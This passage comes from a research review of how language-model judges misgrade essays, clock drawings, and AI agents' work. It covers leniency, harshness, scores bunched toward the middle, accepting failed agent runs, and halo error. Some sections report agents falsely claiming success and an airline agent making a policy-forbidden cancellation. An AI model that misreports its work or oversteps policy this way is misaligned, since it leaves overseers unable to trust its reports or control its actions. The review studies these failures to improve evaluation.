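| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.0 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.5 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −6.3 | −16.7 |
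| Claude Sonnet 4 | −10.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.7 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.7 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −14.8 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9 | −18.4 |

On the Portuguese essays, 11 of the 12 judges were harsher than the human reference. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points too high and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points too low, a spread of 219 points. Nova 2 Lite was not harsh enough to meet the criterion Sunkavalli had set in advance, leaving ten clearly harsh judges and one clearly lenient one. On the English essays, every judge scored below the two trained raters, whose averages differed by at most 1% of the range. Even Llama 3.3 70B, the one lenient judge in Portuguese, scored 19% too low in English.

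These differences don't show in the judges' correlations with the human scores on the Portuguese essays, which are similar (.47 to .56), but they are obvious once a pass mark is set. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the Portuguese essays passed under the human scores but failed under Nova Lite's. On one set of English essays, Sunkavalli took one trained rater's passes as the standard. The judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all the essays in the set, with a median of 66%, while the other trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

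Chance had little to do with the harshness. Sunkavalli reran eleven judges with the randomness in their output minimized, and no judge's average moved by more than 9 points. But the judges returned only numbers, so a judge that writes out its reasons before scoring may behave differently. The audit found no good evidence that the judges showed more halo than trained raters. A sample of human-scored essays was enough to correct most of the average error.

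### Scores drawn towards the middle

Opposite errors at the two ends of a scale can cancel out in an average. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 clock drawings from a screening test for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0, for a drawing nobody could recognise as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The sample had about 100 drawings at each score. The models tended to score the 0s as 1s and the 5s as 4s.

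Any imprecise rater will bunch scores toward the middle to some extent, because a mistaken score for a 0 can only be too high, and one for a 5 can only be too low. But imprecision does not seem to fully explain GPT-5's bunching. Zhang and colleagues also trained an image model on scored clock drawings. It came within one point of the human score 91% of the time, about as often as GPT-5 (92%), but only the image model's scores were distributed much like the human ones. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored drawings, five for each grade, did not eliminate the bunching, and neither did removing the medical vocabulary from the prompt in a separate test.

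These errors matter most near a cut-off. The researchers counted a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment. Of the drawings that people scored 4 or 5, GPT-5 put 81% above the cut-off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro put only 28% there. Because Gemini gave so many scores in the middle of the scale, it would have flagged most of the healthy-looking drawings for follow-up.

Sunkavalli found a similar pattern in the Portuguese essays. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because some essays are in the weakest fifth only because a human rater was unusually hard on them, and even a perfect second rater would score them higher. Sunkavalli ran a fairer test on the English essays by sorting them by one trained rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater.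 On two of the four sets, all eleven judges still compressed the scale. On another set they did not, and on a set of long narrative essays they tended to exaggerate the differences. Central tendency is therefore common in model judges but depends on the task.

Scores can also bunch above the middle. In *GUIDE* (2025), three older models rated research papers more generously than human reviewers did, with average scores of 6.0 to 6.4. The standard deviation of GPT-4o-mini's scores was only about 0.3 points. In Saal and colleagues' terms, this is leniency combined with restriction of range. A developer would learn almost nothing from such scores about which paper was better.

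### Why some judges are generous and others harsh

Other comparisons with human ratings also found both generous and harsh models. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models scored their own and one another's assessments of the risk posed by merchants, and their scores averaged 0.46 points higher than those of 26 human experts. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found four of five judges too generous to other models' answers, while GPT-5.4 was about one percentage point too harsh. Grok 4.3, one of the four generous judges, missed the experts' score by an average of 13 points, but its overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out, so its average was only 2 points too high. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a codebase that a model judge rated 4 out of 5 and a human expert rated 2.

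In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) audited 33 judge set-ups and found that 29 scored AI responses to workplace tasks more harshly than human workers did. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six smaller models on Korean essays and machine-written summaries. On average, the models scored both slightly lower than people did.

Part of the conflict may come from which human scores are used as the reference. Human raters are often lenient, so an accurate judge would look harsh beside them. This could account for some of the severity on the Portuguese essays, whose reference scores came from essay-correction websites with no information about the individual evaluators. It explains the severity on the English essays less well, because trained raters had scored them. It also cannot explain the differences between judges, since no single standard could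 match the scores of both Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Judges may also favour text written by a model. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), the model judge scored teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and a language model's feedback higher. This could explain why judges scored GPT-5-mini's job applications generously and students' essays harshly. But judges also marked down machine-written workplace responses and summaries, so authorship cannot be the only factor.

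Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learn to praise from human writing, because performance reviews and public comments on leaders are mostly positive. This explanation fits the ratings of chief executives, which GPT-5-mini based entirely on what it had learned in training, but it fits the essay scores poorly unless written comments on students' work are mostly critical. Neither Rilke and Sliwka nor Sunkavalli varied what the models had learned, so the explanation remains a guess.

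Scores differ widely between versions of a model, but newer versions are not consistently harsher or more generous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the Portuguese essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4 did, and Sonnet 4.6 then scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave scores 125 points higher than Nova Lite's. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting service, so changes in the service's software may have contributed to these differences.

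Stronger models may be stricter. Among the 12 agents that rated one another in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), those that received higher scores tended to give lower ones (r = −.685). The method may have produced part of this correlation, because a generous judge raises its rivals' scores but not its own. In the essay audit, two of the cheapest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nova Lite, were the harshest judges of the English essays.

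The best-supported explanation is that prompts rarely specify how good work must be to earn a given score, so each judge sets its own standard. GPT-5-mini's leniency disappeared when it had both a measurable result and a scale that defined each grade as a fifth of the workers. A rubric that only names the qualities to look for does not set a standard, because the judge still decides how much of each quality earns a given score. When Sunkavalli replaced the five criteria for the Portuguese essays with a single overall score, some judges became harsher and others more lenient, with shifts of up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the English rubric changed which judges were harshest.

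Smaller changes to the prompt also affect ratings. When Song and colleagues told their judges to be strict, the average score on a five-point scale fell by 0.61 for the essays and 0.26 for the summaries. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three numerical scales on six benchmarks and found that models and people agreed best on the 0-to-5 scale. A developer who changes the model, the rubric or the scale should therefore remeasure the judge's severity.

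## Accepting agents' failed work

Many judges of agents return only a pass or a fail, so leniency here means passing a task that the agent did not complete. Published false acceptance rates for model judges range from under 5% to over 90%, depending on the judge, the task and the agent.

### One failed purchase

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent working on a simulated shopping site. The user asked it to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right product, a 10.4-ounce box of Cocoa Puffs, and put it in the basket, but stopped without checking out. It then told the user, truthfully, that it had found the cheapest such cereal.

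GPT-4o judged whether the agent had achieved the goal, using the request and the record of the agent's steps. It wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal and marked the trajectory as a success, but the record contained no purchase. The agent did almost everything correctly, so the verdict depended on the word "buy" in the request. A developer who used such verdicts to pick training examples would teach the next agent to stop at the basket without completing the purchase.

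### How often judges pass failures

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks came from five benchmarks and ranged from online shopping to work in business software. Six experts on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had caused side effects and whether it had repeated actions without making progress. A second expert also labelled a subset of the trajectories, and the two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

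The researchers then compared twelve model judges with the experts. Their main measure was precision, the share of passed trajectories that had succeeded. The best judge, GPT-4o given a text version of the final web page, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of the trajectories it passed were failures.

That figure differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of failed trajectories that a judge accepts. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reanalysed most of the same trajectories and found that this judge's rate was between 4.7% and 17.9%, depending on the agent. The agents succeeded on only 17% to 33% of their tasks, so even at these rates, failures made up a large share of the trajectories the judge accepted.

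Other agent tasks have produced much higher rates. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models judge about 1,300 trajectories of agents using a web browser or a desktop computer. The agents succeeded on 47% of the browser tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks, according to the benchmarks' own checking programs, some of which the researchers corrected first. Across 14 judge set-ups, the false acceptance rate ranged from 22% for GPT-5 to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Lite. The researchers found this tendency to accept failed work, which they call "agreement bias", in every model they tried, and it was worse with weaker judges or stronger agents. They also warn that weak agents and faulty test sites produce obvious failures, such as long loops and error pages, which can make a judge look better than it is.

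Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias by splitting the judgement into two steps. The model first sees only the task and the opening screen, and writes down what a successful attempt would involve. For the cereal task, these notes might have included a completed checkout. The model then reads the trajectory and judges it with the notes in the prompt. The table gives error rates, in per cent, for six of the set-ups.

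| Judge | False acceptance, ordinary prompt | False acceptance, two steps | False rejection, ordinary prompt | False rejection, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66 | 49 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60 | 35 | 4 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56 | 46 | 8 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 22 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

The two-step method also made all of these judges reject more good work, but it removed more false acceptances than it added false rejections. Asking the same judge repeatedly did much less. On the browser tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 53% of the failures with a single verdict and 52% with the majority of eight. When a model is more likely than not to pass a failure, extra votes tend to confirm the mistake. The choice of labels had a larger effect. The ordinary prompt let the judge answer "partial success", which counted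 as a fail, and without that option the share of failures it passed rose to 64%.

Andrade and colleagues also used the judges as supervisors. Whenever a browser agent declared its task finished, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the trajectory and sent the agent back with comments if it found the task incomplete. The agent succeeded on 45% of tasks without a judge, 46% with the ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge. The ordinary judge's overall agreement had been respectable, but a supervisor can help only when the agent has failed, and in those cases this judge often raised no objection.

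*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a still higher rate in customer service. Im ran 2,160 conversations in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under a written company policy. The benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, failed 1,007 of them. A GPT-4.1-mini judge passed 929 of those, or 92.3%. Two people labelled a sample of 120 conversations without seeing either verdict. From their labels, Im estimates that the judge passed a failed task in 40% of all conversations and failed a successful one in 2%. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations, so these errors were not random.

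### Better agents, more convincing failures

Li's September 2026 study examines how false acceptance changes with the agent's quality. Its main data come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives agents real problems reported in open-source software and runs the projects' tests on their fixes. Li took 35 public submissions that all used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model work through a command line. The submissions differed mainly in the underlying model and its settings. The agents' success rates on the study's 250 problems ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%.

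The judges read the name of the software project, the reported problem and the agent's patch, which is its proposed change to the code. They did not see the test results, the agent's name or anything the agent had written about its work. All three judges in the main analysis scored 8,743 patches. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts partway through because of an outage, so Li reports its results separately.

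| Judge | Median false acceptance rate | Range across the 35 agents | Median false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

Strong and weak agents fail on different problems, so the wide ranges alone do not show that judges treat agents differently. Li therefore compared failures on the same problem. Suppose five agents fail to fix a bug, and a judge accepts agent A's patch and one of the other four. Agent A's acceptance rate on that bug is 100%, the others' is 25%, and the difference is 75 percentage points. Averaging these differences over many problems shows how convincing an agent's failures are, regardless of which problems it fails on.

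This average rose steeply with the agent's success rate. The Spearman correlation was between 0.76 and 0.87 for each judge (mean 0.82), and the average was 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of the agents than for the worse half. Judges also accepted more of the better agents' correct patches, but that increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling good patches from bad ones when a strong agent had written them.

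Li had seen a hint of this in the AgentRewardBench data and recorded the prediction before reading any of the coding verdicts. In the AgentRewardBench data, all 15 evaluators accepted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5.0 points on average, and accepted Llama 3.3's less often, by 6.7 points. Four agents were too few for a significance test. A later comparison of eight submissions labelled OpenHands, another coding agent, gave a mean correlation of 0.94, but it reused the same 250 problems.

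Empty patches, which weak agents sometimes submitted and every judge rejected, do not explain the trend, since the mean correlation was still 0.78 without them. Tests sometimes reject correct patches, and strong agents might write more of those, but this probably does not produce the trend either. Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of disputed patches alongside the maintainers' own solutions and the tests. It disagreed with the tests on 41 of 175 patches that had failed them but that most of the judges had accepted, so some apparent false acceptances may be correct verdicts. However, these disagreements were no more common for strong agents than for weak ones. GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human reviewers had yet checked the patches.

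The trend matters when a developer uses a judge to decide whether a new version of an agent improves on the old one. If the new version's failures are more convincing, the judge overstates the improvement. One update to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined a new version of mini-SWE-agent with a higher effort setting. The agent's success rate fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol.

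Li compared 20 such pairs of versions using each of the three judges. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, only the judge's scores showed a statistically clear improvement, and in 3, only the test results did. In simulations, a judge that was equally accurate but treated all agents alike disagreed with the tests even more often, so the bias does not make every decision worse. The judges also ranked the 35 agents roughly correctly. The risk of a wrong decision is greatest when two versions perform similarly, because a few points of unearned credit can change the result. Ratings of the new version cannot be reliably corrected using error rates measured on the old one.

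### Why the failures pass

One proposed cause is the agent's own account of its work, which can mislead the judge. In one AgentRewardBench task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The Qwen2.5-VL agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another case, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter but reported that the filter was on, and the judge accepted the report. Li also cites work by Advani in which confident closing messages misled judges.

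Li tested this on 21 of the coding agents and 100 of the problems. Each judge assessed every patch under three conditions. One prompt contained only the patch, another added the agent's own closing message, and a third added a message the same agent had written about a different problem. Compared with the patch alone, the agent's own message changed the false acceptance rate by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero, and the 95% intervals exclude average increases above about 3.5 points for any judge.

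Closing messages cannot explain why strong agents' failed patches are more convincing, since the gap of 21 to 26 points appeared when the judges saw no messages. Andrade and colleagues likewise found agreement bias when they gave judges screenshots and actions without the agent's own text. But Li's experiment does not rule out that other kinds of self-report influence judges, because it only added a short message to a patch that the judge could read. In the web cases, the agent's comments ran through the whole trajectory, and a judge without the screenshots had little to check them against. An agent's claims may influence a judge more when the judge cannot see the work they describe.

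Missing evidence is a better-supported explanation, at least for some faults. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where a scripted agent handles refund requests correctly, then inserts one fault at a time into the agent's runs. In one kind of fault, the agent issues a refund without checking that the customer is eligible, but its final reply to the customer is word for word the same as in the correct run.

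A judge based on Qwen2.5 14B that saw only the request and the reply could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of the four categories of this kind, but it flagged the corresponding correct runs equally often because the text it saw was identical. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. When it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs was 69 points rather than 100, so a judge needs both the evidence and an instruction to use it.

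Even then, the step-by-step judge often missed faults in the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge flagged one of the promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. The faults were also artificial and added one at a time in a tidy environment, and an agent's own mistakes are likely to be messier.

More evidence barely changed the judge's verdicts in Im's study. In one conversation, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway and ended the conversation politely, and the judge passed the agent's work. Human labellers found 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, with or without the policy in its prompt. It had received shortened versions of long conversations, but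 when given the full text, it still passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6 of the 11 without the policy.

A simple rule with no language model caught all 11. It failed a conversation if the task called for a change to the database and the agent made none, or if the agent made a change the task didn't call for. Somebody has to specify in advance whether each task calls for a change, and the rule doesn't check whether a change was the right one. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the labellers found a wrong decision about changing the database, mostly because the agent had made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Still, for this kind of failure, a record of what the agent did to the database was more useful than a judge's reading of the conversation.

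Surface quality may explain more of the difference between strong and weak agents. *AgentRewardBench* and Im's study describe failures that look orderly, and the same happens with code. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a service that kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash it under load. A 2026 model gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a program that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. It called the error handling "defensive", so it had picked up on the relevant code but misjudged its effect.

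Better models probably write cleaner and more plausible code even when it is wrong. A weak agent's failed patch may contain an obvious mistake, whereas a strong agent's may fail only on a case that nobody would notice without running the tests. This would explain Li's results, because the judges could read the patches but not run them. It remains a hypothesis, since Li did not vary a patch's appearance while keeping its fault the same.

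To test a version of the idea that strong agents' failures are near misses, Li examined whether judges accept a failure more readily when other agents have solved the same task. They did on the web tasks, but the reverse was true on the coding problems, so failures are not generally harder to recognise on tasks that others can solve. On the web tasks, the model judges' average false acceptance rate was 12.4% when no other agent had succeeded and 23% to 26% when at least one had. On the coding problems, judges were 38 to 48 points less likely to accept a failed patch if every other agent had solved the problem than if none had.

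A failure can also pass after the judge has described it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 test conversations, and the automatic check on the agent flagged none. In an overlapping batch, the check had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. Yet the model judge behind the system had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations.

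The judge's rubric had categories only for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, with none for a wrong basket or an order that went through without proper confirmation. Of 114 notes that described such problems, 113 ended up under tone of voice. Better categories alone would not have stopped a faulty conversation from passing, because the developers had not connected the judge's scores to the pass or fail result. That result depended only on whether the agent had crashed, failed to answer or broken a fixed rule.

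Zhang and colleagues found that the judge was best at catching faults visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, and worse at catching faults that depended on several messages. In one test, a customer asked what was in the basket, mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. Judging the agent's response requires considering the basket, the allergy and the confirmation together. The study covers one product, and the researchers work for the company that makes it, but it shows that a low rate of flagged failures can reflect the surrounding software rather than the judge's reading of the conversation.

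### Rejecting work that succeeded

Automatic evaluation can also be too strict. Web benchmarks' official scoring, which uses fixed rules, recognised only 55.9% of the successes that Lù and colleagues' experts found. In one task, the user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence could fail, because the rule accepted only the words "Acadia National Park". The best model judge recognised 89.8% of successes, but it also passed more failures.

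Model judges become too strict when they apply a standard that the reference does not include. Li had four models judge 1,240 conversations from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o served airline and retail customers. The policy told agents not to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. These violations don't affect the benchmark's reward, which depends only on the final state of the database.

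GPT-6 Sol was the strictest of the four judges. It passed 7% of the failed conversations, but it also rejected 79% of the successful ones. It rejected 350 of Claude's successes and cited the rule about mixed turns in 31.7% of those rejections, but it never cited the rule when rejecting one of GPT-4o's successes. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points below Claude's when measured by the reward, but 17.8 points above it when judged by GPT-6 Sol. The other three judges erred in the opposite direction, passing Claude's failures 17 to 23 points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks.

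GPT-6 Sol was arguably right about the policy, since Claude did break the rule, but its judgment was a poor guide to the outcome that the benchmark measures. Andrade and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a task where an agent had to buy the cheapest product of some kind. The agent searched for the product and bought the first result. If that happened to be the cheapest, the benchmark counted a success, while the two-step judge faulted the agent for never comparing prices. A developer has to decide whether a lucky purchase or a breach of procedure counts as failure before anyone can say whether the judge is too strict.

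Other rejections are errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a contract review in which an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. In Mohammadi's support desk, a judge based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 correct runs, so its verdicts were useless for telling faulty runs from correct ones.

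Strong models can make similar errors when they have more rules to apply. Without the airline and retail policies in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes in Im's sample. With the policies, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human labellers considered correct in every respect, up from 11. The labellers had also found the policies hard to apply. Their kappa for policy compliance was only 0.31, even after they met to agree on criteria.

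## Halo: when one impression affects every score

A single pass or fail verdict does not show a developer what an agent did badly, so many rubrics have the judge score several qualities separately. These scores are useful only if each reflects its own quality. In halo error, one impression of the work affects every score.

### Thorndike's cadets

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo error in military ratings. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), he concluded that raters thought of a person in general as "rather good or rather inferior" and let that feeling affect their judgements of separate qualities.

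An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives some of Thorndike's figures. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets on the Army's rating scale, intelligence correlated .58 with leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. It is hard to see why physique should be almost as closely related to intelligence as leadership is. In further ratings of the same cadets, general ability as an officer had an average correlation of .67 with flying ability, a highly specialised skill.

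### True and illusory halo

High correlations between scores may reflect real correlations between the qualities being rated, not rater error. *Ubiquitous Halo* (Cooper, 1981) calls the real correlation true halo and the correlation that the rater adds illusory halo. If correctness and security really have a correlation of .5 across a group of coding agents, a judge whose scores show the same correlation may be accurate, and a judge whose scores for the two are unrelated has missed a real relationship.

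Suppose two agents each repair an online shop's payment code, and both an expert and a model judge score their work from 1 to 5. Agent A's code writes customers' card numbers to a log file, but its polished report doesn't mention this. Agent B's code is better, but its report is curt and confusing.

| | Agent A, expert | Agent A, judge | Agent B, expert | Agent B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
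| Security | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Communication | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 10 | 8 |

The polished report raises all three of Agent A's scores, and the poor report lowers Agent B's scores below what its code deserves. The judge prefers A by five points, while the expert slightly prefers B. If the developer requires at least a 3 for security, A passes when it should fail. The judge marks one agent up and the other down, so this is not leniency.

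To test whether A's report influenced the security score, the developer could rewrite the report in plainer words, leave the code unchanged and run the judge again. If the judge bases the security score only on the code, the score should not change. This example illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is. In Li's experiment with coding agents, adding an agent's closing message to its patch barely changed the judges' verdicts.

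### Whether halo does harm

In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) questioned the usual view that halo is a serious fault. They argued that researchers had not separated true from illusory halo in workplace ratings, and that the consequences of halo were often unclear. They proposed a moratorium on using halo measures to evaluate ratings in applied research. Murphy and Balzer's earlier finding that error indices were almost uncorrelated with accuracy supports their case.

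A judge can show more halo and still be more accurate, as a small calculation shows. Suppose agents' true levels of correctness and security each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of .5. The judge observes each quality with independent noise, which also has a variance of 1.

- If the judge estimates each quality only from its own evidence, its average squared error is 0.50, and its two sets of estimates have a correlation of .25.
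- If the judge makes the best use of both pieces of evidence for each quality, its average squared error falls to 0.47, and the correlation rises to .69.

A careful agent probably writes code that is both correct and secure, so evidence of one is some evidence of the other. A judge that uses this evidence when scoring each quality is more accurate, and its scores are more strongly correlated than the qualities themselves.

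This defence works only if the judge gives related evidence the weight it deserves, and a tidy report is weak evidence of secure code. The harm also depends on how the developer uses the scores. Halo may matter little to a developer choosing the best agent overall, but one deciding whether an agent needs more security training loses the information the separate security score was meant to provide.

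### Model judges that confuse criteria

Early studies of model judges found that their scores for different qualities were far more strongly correlated than human scores were. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 score summaries of news articles on four qualities in a single reply. These included coherence (how well the sentences work together) and consistency (whether the facts match the article). GPT-4's scores for these two qualities had a correlation of .979, compared with .315 for human experts.

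The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and a narrow spread of scores lowers a correlation. But another reason to expect halo is that a model writes its scores one after another, and each score becomes part of the text from which it generates the next. Stureborg and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 by moving coherence from first to fourth place in the reply. The model's coherence scores agreed slightly less with the experts' in the later places, with a rank correlation of .400 in first place, .391 in second, .359 in third and .368 in fourth.

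Models can also confuse criteria when a prompt asks about only one. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) took good texts, such as summaries of conversations, and introduced one kind of flaw at a time. In one conversation, Brian tells Josh that other tablet brands are better than Apple. The researchers changed the summary so that Brian recommended Apple and warned against Samsung. The new sentence was false but still fluent, so only the accuracy scores should have fallen.

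Across many such texts, a contradicted fact lowered GPT-3.5's score for contradiction by 3.68 points on average, but it also lowered the scores for fluency by 2.80 and grammar by 2.78. Spelling mistakes had a narrower effect, lowering the grammar score by 3.65 points and the coherence score by 1.16. GPT-3.5's scores therefore distinguished the criteria to some extent, but a contradiction lowered them on almost every criterion.

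GPT-4 detected the intended flaws better than GPT-3.5 did, but it also changed unrelated scores more. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically for judging, did worst on both counts. Hu and colleagues told the models to use only the stated criterion, but the improvements were slight and unstable. Having a model list the relevant problems before scoring, or check its own evaluation afterwards, did not reliably help either. The models even reacted to grammar and contradictions when the prompt left the criterion blank, so vague definitions cannot be the whole cause.

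These models are several generations old, but greater capability may not solve the problem. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), cites research in which larger reasoning models were more likely to let one criterion interfere with another.

### Rubrics that collapse into one score

When scores on five criteria nearly always move together, they supply little more information than a single score. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares models' answers to 500 difficult questions with a baseline model's answers. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B) each rated the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Averaged over the judges, the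 rank correlation was above .93 for most pairs of criteria. Some of this correlation could be true halo, because a better model may give answers that are both more correct and more complete.

The researchers also checked how well the five scores accounted for the overall verdict, using a formula of this form:

overall = b₀ + b₁ · correctness + b₂ · completeness + b₃ · safety + b₄ · conciseness + b₅ · style

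They estimated the weights from the judge's own scores, and also tried a version with squares and products of the criteria. The better version left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. A single general impression cannot fully explain DeepSeek's verdicts, because if one impression had determined all six scores, the five criteria would have predicted the overall verdict well.

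The benchmark's published ranking hides this problem. It converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which summarise each model's wins and losses in one number. After the conversion, the same formula explained 99.8% of the variation.

Feuer and colleagues also used Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistently each criterion's scores went together across questions. Alpha was about .90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style, which they took as a sign that the benchmark might suit these criteria. Zhu warns that alpha, like KR-20, does not necessarily rank judges by accuracy.

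Overlapping criteria can still be worth keeping. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) analysed 210 attempts at consulting tasks by research agents and found that its five rubric criteria probably measured only two or three distinct qualities. Yet each criterion added some information to the decision to accept or reject an attempt. Two criteria that agree on most work can differ in the few cases where one reveals a serious fault. Still, an average of the five would suggest that the rubric had measured more separate qualities than it did.

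### Essay judges and trained raters

Sunkavalli's essay audit tried more carefully to separate the judges' error from true halo. On the Portuguese essays, each judge's scores on the five criteria had an average correlation between .48 and .79, compared with .64 for the human scores. Students who write well in one respect often write well in others, so Sunkavalli treated these figures as mostly true halo. The main test used residual halo, the correlation that a Rasch model leaves unexplained.

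The twelve judges had an average residual halo of .26, ranging from .15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to .49 for Nova 2 Lite. None of the six Claude models was above .22. The Portuguese essays had no second set of human scores, so Sunkavalli's advance plan compared the judges with the trained raters of two sets of English essays. Those raters had a residual halo of .00 to .07 on one set and .26 on the other, for a combined baseline of .148. The judges' average had to exceed this baseline by more than .10 and did so by .116. The judges therefore seemed to show at least as much halo as trained people, though the result passed the threshold very narrowly.

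However, the judges and the people had used different forms on different essays. The result reversed when Sunkavalli had eleven of the judges score the same traits of the same English essays as the trained raters and fitted one Rasch model to everyone's scores on each set.

| English essays | Judges, median | Judges, range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | .19 | .07–.36 | .36 and .47 |
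| Second set | .37 | .27–.58 | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the human rater with the higher halo on either set. On the second set, Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B fell between the two human raters, and the other judges showed less halo than both.

The second analysis matched the essays and the form, but it also changed whose scores determined the estimate of each essay's quality. Human residual halo rose sharply, although the human scores were the same as before. The likely reason is that residuals depend on the statistical model's estimate of how good an essay is. The human scores determined that estimate in the first analysis, but in the second, eleven judges outnumbered two people. If a person then thought an essay was better than the judges did, that person's residuals would rise on every trait, even if the person was right. The second analysis may therefore overstate human halo,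 and the first may have hidden some of it.

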